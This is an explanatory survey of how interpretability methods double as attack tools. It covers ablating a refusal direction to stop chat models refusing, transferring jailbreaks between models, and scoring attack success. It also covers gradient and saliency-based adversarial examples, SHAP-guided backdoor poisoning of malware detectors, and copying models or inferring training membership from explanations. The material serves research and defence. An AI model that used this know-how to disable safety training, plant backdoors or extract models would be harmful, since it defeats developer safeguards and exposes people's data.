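# Interpretability tools used to attack the AI systems they explain

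## What interpretability tools measure, and what access an attacker needs

Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies how a trained model produces its outputs. These models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic governed by millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so a developer can read every one and still not know why the model turned down one request and answered another. Interpretability tools are meant to attach meaning to the weights, and developers use them mostly to debug models and check them for hidden problems.

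Interpretability tools also help people who want a model to fail. A researcher who finds the internal signal that makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests has also found what to remove to stop it refusing. This double use almost follows from the definition of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. That definition covers attackers' goals as well. The review lists better jailbreaks among the applications, because developers who find a failure first can fix it first. Jailbreaks are techniques that make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse.

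### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the usual design, the transformer, this vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running vector that every layer of the network adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe the steps in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Within each layer, an attention component brings in information from the token and those before it, and then a second component, the MLP, processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

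Suppose the stream held only three numbers. A token might enter as (1, 0, 2), the first layer might add (0, 3, −1) and the second (2, 0, 0), and the stream would end at (3, 3, 1). Real streams hold thousands of numbers. The stream's values at one layer, for one piece of input, are the model's activations at that layer. Later layers work from the same stream, so anyone who edits it partway through changes what the model computes afterwards.

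After its first round of training, a model only continues text. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on preferences between answers. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes safety training as a part of this second phase that discourages harmful responses. Refusal is therefore a learned pattern in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, not a separate rule. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that such training makes fairly shallow changes to what the model had already learned, which would explain why it can be easy to undo.

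### What each tool puts out

For each input or internal value, a *gradient* measures how much the output would change relative to a small change in that value. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score for "cat" by 0.05, the gradient at that pixel is 5. Training relies on gradients, so anyone who has the weights can compute them with standard software.

An *attribution* is a score for how much each input feature contributed to one output, often shown as a heat map over an image or as highlighted words. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, and others delete parts of the input and record how the output changes. The scores can be misleading, since gradient methods give only a first approximation, and Sharkey and colleagues point to tests in which some of them produced maps that did not depend on the model.

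A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a text is in French. It outputs a label or a probability. A *direction* is a vector in activation space that tracks a concept or behaviour. How far an activation extends along that vector indicates how strongly the concept is present. Training a simple enough probe also produces a direction.

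Probes require somebody to name the concept in advance, but a *sparse autoencoder* does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. It outputs a list of the dictionary entries, called features, that are active on a given text, and people or other models then label them. The rebuilt activations lose a lot of information. When researchers inserted a dictionary of 16 million entries into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

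All of these tools only read the model's internals, but steering and ablation change its behaviour. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and *ablation* removes a component or direction from the computation. If a concept lay along the first number of the toy stream, steering might turn (3, 3, 1) into (5, 3, 1), and ablation would turn it into (0, 3, 1).

The division between reading a model's internals and changing them matters for evidence as well as for attacks. A probe detects correlation, so it can succeed on a signal that the model never uses. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend treating probe results as hypotheses and testing them by intervention. For an attacker, a successful intervention is also the attack. Arditi and colleagues confirmed their account of refusal by ablating one direction in each of 13 chat models, which largely stopped the models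 from refusing. Gradients are harder to classify. Computing them changes nothing in the model, but an attacker can use them to find which changes to the input would move the output, and that is enough to write a hostile input.

### Levels of access

Security researchers distinguish black-box access (queries and outputs only), white-box access (weights, activations and gradients) and degrees of grey-box access in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds "de facto white-box" access, where users can run any process on a model but cannot copy it. The paper has no separate category for systems that return an explanation with each answer, although that difference would matter to an attacker.

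| Access | Tools that work | Attacks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Attribution by altering the input and comparing answers | Hand-written prompts, trial and error, prompts borrowed from other models |
| Outputs with an explanation | The above, plus whatever attribution the provider returns | The above, with the search aimed at the features the explanation marks |
| Hosted service exposing internals | All of them, within the host's limits | Gradient-guided inputs, steering and ablation on the host's machines |
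| Full weights | All of them | The above, plus permanent edits, retraining and redistribution |

Most users of commercial models have only the first level of access, as do most outside evaluators, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). But even this access can reveal something about a model's internals. Some services return the probabilities of candidate tokens along with the text, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that these can be enough to work out details of a model's architecture. An explanation computed from gradients also reveals a little about the internals. Operators cannot always withhold explanations, because people harmed by automated decisions may have a right to one in some jurisdictions, including the European Union.

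The third level of access exists because large models are expensive to run. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) built a service that inserts a researcher's experiment into a run of a large model on shared hardware and returns the requested activations or gradients. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European pilot of a similar service. NDIF hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, so it saves an attacker the cost of hardware but doesn't reveal anything secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial interfaces to closed models do not offer activations or gradients.

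A user who has the full weights can run the model without the provider. The provider then can't log the queries, and the user can delete the system prompt, the standing instructions the provider places before every conversation.

### Why an attack may carry over to a closed model

An attacker who faces a closed model can develop a prompt on an open model and then enter it into the closed one. The attacker cannot do the same with a direction, because its numbers have meaning only in the activations of the model it came from, and a service that only accepts and returns text provides no way to insert it.

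Attack prompts developed on one model can work on another. In 2024 Casper and colleagues reported that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models at the time, were inputs computed on open models. But transfer is erratic, and Angell and colleagues studied why. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models, sampled ten responses to each, and compared all 380 source-to-target pairs. A prompt was more likely to succeed on the second model if it worked strongly on the first and if the two models represented ordinary text similarly. They measured similarity by checking how often harmless prompts that were close together in one model's activations were also close together in the other's. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so low similarity does not guarantee safety.

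They also made models more alike on purpose, by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. The same method could threaten closed models, since imitation needs only outputs, but this is an extrapolation because every model in the study was open-weight. Closed services can also put separate filters on requests and answers, and a prompt tuned on an open model without filters has not been tuned to get past them.

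### How researchers score attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour, according to a grader. The simplest grader counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". Other graders are classifiers trained to detect harmful content, or language models prompted to judge the response. Arditi and colleagues report both a phrase-matching score for refusal and a classifier's score for harm, because a response can contain no stock phrases and still be gibberish.

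The choice of scoring method can decide whether an attack appears to succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small, mostly older open-weight models. One attack translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and translated the answers back. Its success rate was 96.0% when scored by phrase matching and 2.7% when scored by a model judge. When they read 50 final responses from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English, so the 96.0% clearly measures something other than harm. The 2.7% may also be inaccurate, because nobody had validated the judge against human ratings.

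Human ratings point the same way. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, paid five people to rate 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored responses 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of 17 jailbreaks ran partly opposite to the human one (a correlation of −0.39). Their own grader gives zero for a refusal and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is:

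score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

An answer that does not refuse and is rated 0.25 for specificity and 0.5 for convincingness scores 0.375. This grader's average error was 0.01, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

The success rate also depends on how many tries a study allows per request, which varies between studies. It is a fraction of requests, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per try becomes 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. In one published comparison, one method drew on 392 responses per request and its rival got a single response; the reported rates were 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also show that a judge that is 80%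 accurate on two equally vulnerable systems can score one at 60% and the other at 46% if its mistakes are skewed differently on each. Some test requests are also harmless, such as a question in one set about how to use adult dating apps.

Still, repeated tries are a realistic attack as well as a statistical problem, because attackers may ask as often as they like. A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times, without a jailbreak, and the model judge marked at least one response as a success for half of the requests.

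A jailbroken model's answer may look harmful but be wrong. Checking bomb instructions for accuracy is difficult and unsafe, so in *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made models refuse mathematics questions, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. Accuracy fell by up to 92% under some attacks and hardly at all under others, even when the attacks got past refusal about equally often.

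That loss shrinks as models improve. In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to the company's models and tested them on five multiple-choice science benchmarks. The small Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The loss may be larger on longer tasks: in a preliminary test where a variant of Opus 4.6 acted as an agent, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. Much of the difference between models came from the 19 jailbreaks that disguised the request with ciphers, which weaker models failed to decode. An attacker who can edit the activations doesn't need to disguise the request, and so avoids these decoding errors.

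## Attribution maps used to alter images and poison malware detectors

The first attacks of this kind came almost a decade before chatbots like GPT-4. They targeted image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and output a score for each class of object. Explaining such a network and fooling it can start with almost the same calculation.

### One gradient, two uses

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to show which parts of a photograph had led a classifier to its answer. They took the score S_c that the network gives to a class c, such as "dog", and differentiated it with respect to every pixel of the image:

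w = ∂S_c / ∂(image)

Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score, before the network's last step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They preferred it because the probability of "dog" can rise only because the scores of other classes fall. Close to the original image, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w. The saliency map shows the size of each weight and ignores its sign. A large value marks a pixel where the least change affects the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and an attacker would look for the same pixels.

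A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used an input gradient to build adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a model answer wrongly. They differentiated the training cost J, a measure of how badly the model does on an input x whose correct label is y. Training lowers this cost by adjusting the weights. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, leaves the weights alone and raises the cost by adjusting the input:

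change to x = ε × sign(∂J / ∂x)

Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, depending on which direction raises the cost.

For most classifiers the cost is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If P_k is the probability of class k, some calculus then gives

∂J/∂x = (sum over all classes k of P_k × ∂S_k/∂x) − ∂S_y/∂x

The attacker's gradient is therefore a mixture of the gradients that saliency maps display. The attack keeps only the signs of the gradient values, which saliency maps discard when they show only the sizes.

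A simple image classifier could take three pixels, a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and answer "cat" if the score 3a − b + 0.5c − 1 is positive. At a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and c = 0.4, the score is 0.6. The gradient is (3, −1, 0.5), so a saliency map would show a as the brightest pixel. Lowering a by just over 0.2 makes the score negative and changes the answer. Lowering c alone cannot change the answer, because c would have to fall by more than 1.2 and it starts at 0.4. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction lowers the score. This lowers the score by 4.5 × ε, so an ε of 0.14 is enough. The pixels become 0.46, 0.54 and 0.26, and the score drops to −0.03.

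The change needed per pixel shrinks as images get larger. Changing each of n pixels by ε moves the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable, because designers build them mostly from linear parts to make them easy to train. On images of handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On a photograph, an ε of 0.007, which is about the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change a large classifier's answer.

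The gradient also helped to defend the network. When the researchers trained a larger version on both clean and altered images, its error rate on the altered ones fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, so training on them rarely includes the combinations that cause errors.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* bases its attack on the assumption that a network is close to linear around any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by locating the regions of input space in which a network is exactly linear. It found that ordinary images and their adversarial versions lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The attack works anyway,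 so a linear approximation evidently doesn't have to describe a network accurately to fool it.

### Changing only a few pixels

The fast gradient sign method alters the whole image. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, wanted to alter as few pixels as possible and to choose the wrong answer in advance. They adapted the saliency map, until then a visualisation tool, into what they called an adversarial saliency map. To turn a 0 into a 7, for instance, their method repeats three steps:

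1. It computes how much each class score would change if each pixel became brighter. With 784 pixels and ten digits, this gives 7,840 numbers.
2. It rates every pixel. A pixel gets zero if brightening it would lower the score for 7, or would raise the other nine scores taken together. Otherwise its rating is the rise in the score for 7 multiplied by the fall in the others.
3. It brightens the pixels with the highest rating and runs the network again. It stops when the network answers 7 or when it has changed too many pixels.

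Very few pixels pass the second step's test on their own, so the method rates them in pairs. Suppose one pixel would raise the target's score by 5 but also raise the other scores by 0.1, and a second would lower the target's score by 0.5 and the others by 6. Each fails on its own, but together they raise the target's score by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9, for a rating of 26.55.

Papernot and colleagues tried to make a classifier misread each of 30,000 images of digits as each of the nine other digits. They succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784, and each took less than a second. Darkening pixels worked less often, in 64.7% of attempts. Volunteers correctly identified about 90% of the altered digits when the method had changed less than about 14% of the pixels, compared with 95.3% of the unaltered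 digits.

These figures come from a small, early network and very simple images, so they don't predict success rates on modern classifiers. The attacker also needs the network's weights, though not its training data.

One experiment started from a blank image, and the pixels the method chose for 0, 2, 3 and 5 formed recognisable digits. The attacker's map had shown what the network uses to recognise those digits, as an explanation is supposed to do.

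### A proof that connects explanations and attacks

A shared calculation doesn't prove that explaining a model always helps to attack it. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves an exact relationship between the two, but for a much stricter kind of explanation than a heat map. It defines an explanation of a prediction as a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. The guarantee must fail if any value is left out of the set. A counterexample is the same kind of set, but it guarantees a different prediction.

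They illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. It has two explanations for the prediction "will wait":

- The restaurant has some customers, and the expected wait is an hour or less.
- It is a weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the expected wait is an hour or less.

Each counterexample breaks at least one condition in each explanation. A wait of over an hour breaks both. If the wait is an hour or less, the first explanation fails only if the restaurant is empty or full, rather than having "some" customers. The second then fails if it is a weekday or the restaurant is in the top price band. This gives exactly three counterexamples. Applying the same procedure to them gives back the two explanations.

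If an explanation and a counterexample did not contradict each other on any feature, some input could match both, and the model would have to make two different predictions for it, which is impossible. Every explanation must therefore contradict every counterexample on at least one feature. Someone who knows all the explanations can work out all the counterexamples, then find the nearest adversarial example by changing a given input only where it contradicts the closest counterexample. Even a single explanation narrows the search, since any successful attack on an input that matches it must change at least one of its features.

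In practice, finding such explanations takes a lot of computation. It requires solving NP-hard problems, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore tested small networks trained to tell two digits apart, and let only a small patch of the image vary. In one image of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and a single black pixel anywhere in it guaranteed the answer "5". The only counterexample made all 20 pixels white, and the network classified that image as a 6.

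The theorem does not cover saliency maps and other common attributions, because they do not provide this kind of guarantee. The theorem became more relevant to practical attacks when researchers stopped requiring guarantees over all inputs. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) considers only inputs within a chosen distance of the original, and defines an explanation as a minimal set of features that, if held fixed, rules out any adversarial example within that distance. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) applies the same restriction to contrastive explanations, which are sets of features whose change would alter the prediction. If a contrastive explanation exists within the distance, so does an adversarial example.

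Some explanations are adversarial examples in all but purpose. A counterfactual explanation might tell a rejected loan applicant that the bank's model would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that both can come from solving the same problem, which is to find an input x′ that minimises

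distance(x, x′) + λ × distance(output for x′, desired output)

Here x is the original input and λ sets the weight given to reaching the desired output. Attacks can also help produce explanations. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) generates batches of adversarial attacks that change few features, because each one narrows down what the explanation must contain, which speeds up the search.

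### Shapley values

An attacker who wants to get malware past a detector has less freedom than one who alters images, because careless edits can stop a program from working. It therefore helps to know which few features matter most. The best-known attack that used an explanation method to find them relied on Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit.

The Shapley value measures how much each fact about a file contributes to a detector's rating, averaged over every order in which the facts could be added. For example, suppose a detector rates files from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainly malicious. Its rating is 0.1 with no information, 0.4 given only that the file lacks a valid signature, 0.2 given only that the file has an odd size, and 0.9 given both facts. If the missing signature comes first, it adds 0.3 and the size adds 0.5. If the size comes first, it adds 0.1 and the missing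 signature adds 0.7. The averages are 0.5 for the missing signature and 0.3 for the size, which together account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

In general, let v(S) be the model's output when it knows only the features in a set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is what i then adds. The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so for large models people use software such as SHAP, which uses shortcuts to calculate or estimate the values. One version only needs to be able to query the model.

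### Planting a backdoor in a malware detector

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues used SHAP to plan a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants. Security companies train their detectors on huge numbers of files, many from platforms where anyone can submit a file and antivirus programs label it as malicious or harmless. An attacker can therefore add files to the training data but cannot choose their labels.

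The attacker first computes SHAP values on the detector or a similar model and adds up their absolute values over many files to find the most influential features. The attacker then chooses a value for each of these features to form a pattern, gives harmless programs this pattern, and submits them. Because the programs are still harmless, they are correctly labeled "harmless", and the detector learns during training that the pattern is a sign of a harmless file. Finally, the attacker adds the pattern to malware.

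The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training files, each described by 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data, or 6,000 files, using a pattern of eight features. They then added the pattern to malware that the detector would have caught without the attack, and it caught less than 3% of these files. The detector's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so routine testing would not have revealed the problem.

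This result assumes an attacker who has access to the detector and its training data and can set any feature at will. In a real Windows program, an attacker can't set most features that freely. Severi and colleagues built a tool that could reliably edit 17 features, and they also tested attackers with less access. All of these attackers knew which features the detector used. The results below are for the same type of detector, a collection of decision trees, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The number of features in the pattern varies between rows.

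| What the attacker has | Features the attacker can edit | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| The detector and its training data | All | 3% |
| A different model as a stand-in | All | About 18% |
| Queries to the detector | 17 | 45% |
| A different model as a stand-in | 17 | 55% |
| A stand-in, a fifth of the training data, and a less conspicuous pattern | 17 | About 89% |

Even the results in the middle rows would be serious for a security company, because the attacker could reuse one pattern on many different pieces of malware. But the last row shows how much the attack depends on access. The attacker also could not use every file. In a test with 100 malicious programs for each of two patterns, some files could not take the pattern, and only 61% to 66% of those that did were still malicious when they ran.

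### How well defences worked

Severi and colleagues tested three ways to find poisoned files before training. The best was an isolation forest, an algorithm that looks for data points easily separated from the rest. Against patterns made of rare or uninformative values, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 harmless ones. Detection of marked malware then recovered from below 60% to 99%. The other two methods brought it back to 74% at most on the same detector.

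The isolation forest only worked when it examined the 32 most important features, so defenders, like the attackers, needed a ranking of features. On the full feature set, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

It also failed against a less conspicuous pattern, made of values that already occur together in real harmless programs, and removed only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files. However, this pattern was much weaker when the attacker could edit only 17 features, and the detector still caught 83% of the marked malware without any defence.

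Later research improved both attacks and defences. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found that existing backdoors in malware detectors could be detected, and proposed a stealthier one that protects only a single author's malware. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) designed a defence that exploits the attackers' need for influential features. It takes the files labelled harmless and groups them by their values on the 16 most important features, which tends to put poisoned files together in small groups. It then treats the largest group as clean and trains a model on that group and the known malware. It keeps adding the groups on which the model performs best, and treats those left at the end as suspect.

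In tests on a tenth of the EMBER data with 4% of the training files poisoned, discarding the suspect groups reduced the success rate of the stronger attacks from 98.7% to about 7%, and that of the less conspicuous one from 49.0% to 1.5%. The cleaned detectors wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless files, which is a problem for companies whose customers have to deal with every false alarm. A gentler version kept the suspect files but replaced their most important values. It caused fewer false alarms, but in several tests the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. Severi and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows about the defence could adapt to it, though probably with a lower success rate.

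### Did the attackers need an explanation?

Attacks on image classifiers would have existed without saliency maps. Anyone who can train a network can compute its gradients, and Goodfellow and colleagues cite earlier work that had already found adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimisation method. Papernot and colleagues used a saliency map to rank pixels, which let them change fewer of them.

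*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), which has the same lead author as the malware attack, offers a more direct comparison for backdoors. It tested four ways to choose features for a backdoor in a detector of malicious network traffic. One used SHAP, two used importance scores from a decision tree, and one picked features at random. One of the decision-tree scores, which measures how well a feature separates the two classes, worked best on average. It reached a 95% success rate with 1% of the training data poisoned. Random choice occasionally found useful features but did worse overall. Knowing which features matter therefore seems to help an attacker, but a fairly basic method can identify them. This is weaker evidence against the usefulness of interpretability than it may look, because a decision tree's importance scores are also a simple form of explanation.

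In the original attack, SHAP could also guide the choice of values. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) isolated this step in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. They always chose the features with SHAP and compared eight ways to set the values, using the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER, again with 1% of the training data poisoned. On the newer data, the choice of files to poison mattered far more than whether SHAP was used to set the values. When the attacker poisoned randomly chosen harmless files, none of the eight methods succeeded more than 17.4% of the time. When the attacker picked harmless files that resembled malware, using the rarest values succeeded 99.1% of the time, and a method that used SHAP succeeded 99.0%.

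Both of these methods were easy to detect, and an isolation forest found nearly all of the poisoned files. Some others were much harder to detect and still succeeded more than 90% of the time on the newer data, including one that used SHAP to choose the values and one that did not. Utomo and colleagues always used SHAP to choose the features, so they cannot say how well the attack would work without it. They also changed only the lists of features that describe each program, and did not test whether real malware would still run with these values.

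## Explanations shown to users: copied models, exposed training data and bypassed refusals

The attackers who poisoned malware detectors had to compute their own explanations, using the detector or a stand-in for it, but some services return an explanation with every answer. A credit model might list the facts that counted against an applicant, and an image classifier might return a heat map. Because the company keeps the weights secret, many researchers would call this black-box access. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, that the term covers very different levels of access. A service that returns a gradient gives an attacker far more information than one that returns only "approved" or "refused".

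### Copying a model from its gradients

The easiest model to copy is a linear one, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant called the intercept. Its gradient is the list of weights, whatever the input. The three-pixel classifier in the previous section had the score 3a − b + 0.5c − 1, so its gradient is (3, −1, 0.5). An attacker can read all three weights from one gradient explanation, then work out the intercept from the score that came with it.

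Without explanations, the attacker has to solve for the unknowns one at a time. With all three pixels at 0, the score is −1, which is the intercept. Setting a to 1 raises the score to 2, so the first weight is 3. The other two weights take one query each, for a total of four. A model with 1,000 inputs has 1,001 unknowns, so an attacker who sees only outputs needs 1,001 queries, but one query is enough if the service also returns the gradient. Both counts assume that the service reports exact scores.

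Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved a similar result for networks with two layers. Such a network has d inputs and h hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on only if it is positive:

f(x) = sum over all units i of w_i × max(A_i · x, 0)

Here A_i is the list of weights that unit i gives to the inputs, and w_i is the weight of that unit in the output. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is linear and its gradient stays the same. When unit i switches, the gradient changes by exactly w_i × A_i or its negative. The attack follows a random line through the input space, uses binary search to find the points where the gradient changes, and records each change.

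For the network f(x, y) = 2 × max(x, 0) + 3 × max(y, 0), the gradient changes twice along the straight line from (−1, −2) to (3, 2). It starts at (0, 0), becomes (2, 0) when x turns positive, and becomes (2, 3) when y does. The two changes, (2, 0) and (0, 3), are the weights of the two units. They do not show on which side of its switching point each unit is active, so the attacker works this out by solving equations built from 2h ordinary outputs, where h is the number of units.

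When each query returns a gradient as well as an output, the number of queries needed to copy a network with d inputs and h hidden units grows in proportion to h × log h and does not depend on d. With outputs alone, it grows at least in proportion to d × h. Gradients reduce the number of queries because each query returns more numbers. For a network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, which has 100,100 weights, a query returns one number without the gradient and 1,001 with it. The proof requires exact gradients and assumes that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights.

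Most networks in use are deeper than this, so Milli and colleagues also tested a cruder method, which trains a copy to match both the outputs and the gradients of the original. On images of handwritten digits, their copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. Averaging the gradients over several noisy versions of the image, a common way to make heat maps look cleaner, made practically no difference.

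The saving was smaller, about tenfold, for the larger image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet-18, and gradients barely helped an attacker who tried to copy VGG11 with a ResNet. Oksuz and colleagues describe a later attack, MEGEX, that needs no real images. It took 2.5 million queries to copy a classifier of small photographs to 81% accuracy, while a similar method without gradients took 20 million. A company should still notice a customer who sends 2.5 million queries.

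### Copying a model from counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation, such as the income that would have secured a loan, is more useful to a rejected applicant than a gradient, but it also helps an attacker find the model's decision threshold. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $30,000. A refusal at $22,000 shows only that the threshold is higher than that. If the lender adds that $31,000 would have been enough, the attacker can infer that the threshold lies between the two figures. If the lender always names the lowest sufficient income, one refusal reveals the exact threshold.

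*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes attacks that used counterfactual explanations to copy three small neural networks. The attacker sends the model a set of records, collects its answer and one counterfactual for each, and trains a copy on both. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original on new records. The last column is for an attacker who gets no explanations but sends more queries.

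| What the model predicts | Agreement after 250 queries | Agreement after 1,000 queries | Agreement without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 92% | 94–95% | 81% (8,059 queries) |
| Reoffending within two years | 90–91% | 92–94% | 71–85% (1,192 queries) |
| Default on credit card payments | 98% | 98–99% | 89% (4,948 queries) |

The comparison probably overstates how much counterfactuals help an attacker. The copy of the income model made without explanations was right about 76% of the time, but about three-quarters of the people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a copy that always predicted $50,000 or less would have done about as well. Counterfactuals balance the training data because each one has the opposite answer to the query it explains. An attacker without explanations could also balance the data, but Aïvodji and colleagues did not test that.

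A copy that agrees with the original over 90% of the time after 250 queries is a serious problem for a company that wants to keep its model secret. The attacker did not need to know the network's design. Knowing what realistic records look like mattered more. With inputs chosen completely at random, agreement on the income model was only 84–86% after 1,000 queries. Agreement rose when the service offered several different counterfactuals per query, which also helps applicants by letting them choose the easiest change.

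Oksuz and colleagues report that later attacks have used the nearest possible counterfactuals to recover some simpler models exactly, including decision trees. Anyone with a good copy of a model has full access to the copy's weights and gradients, and can use it in place of the original to prepare the attacks described in the previous section.

Companies have few good defences. They can limit the number of queries, but 250 queries look like ordinary use, and an attacker can spread them over several accounts. They can watermark the model to recognise copies, but this only helps if the thief offers the copy to the public. Slightly distorting heat maps also does little. In one test that Oksuz and colleagues cite, it changed the accuracy of the copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. Adding calibrated noise to counterfactuals removed most of their value to the attacker, but it also makes the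 advice less useful to applicants.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, consider copying unavoidable for any model that people can query, and think explanations only make it easier. They are more worried about the people whose records are in the training data.

### Who was in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has someone's record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a model was trained only on records of a psychiatric clinic's patients, membership reveals that the person was a patient there.

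Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, and confidence affects the size of the gradient. For a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability p, the gradient of the probability is p × (1 − p) × the weights. The multiplier is 0.24 at p = 0.6 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the gradient is about 24 times as large for the less certain prediction. Shokri and colleagues' attack measures how widely the scores in an explanation vary. If they vary less than a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. To choose the threshold, the attacker trains similar models on similar data, knowing which records each model trained on.

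Shokri and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal which records a model was trained on. They used six datasets, with equal numbers of records from inside and outside the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. Explanations that trace the output back through the network, such as gradients and integrated gradients, leaked membership in the training data on two datasets, one of shopping histories and one of Texas hospital stays. The attack did no better than guessing on the other four, which were two sets of photographs, one of diabetes patients and one of census records.

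Overfitting explains part of this pattern. The Texas model was 98% accurate on its training data and 52% accurate on new data, while the census model was 85% accurate on both and so treated members and non-members alike. But one of the photograph models was even more overfitted than the Texas model, and its gradients still didn't reveal membership because they varied too much from one image to the next.

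When Shokri and colleagues gave the attacker the gradient explanation, the prediction and the model's error on the record, the attack did no better than with the most informative of the three alone. The leak from explanations therefore matters most when a service returns them but hides its probabilities.

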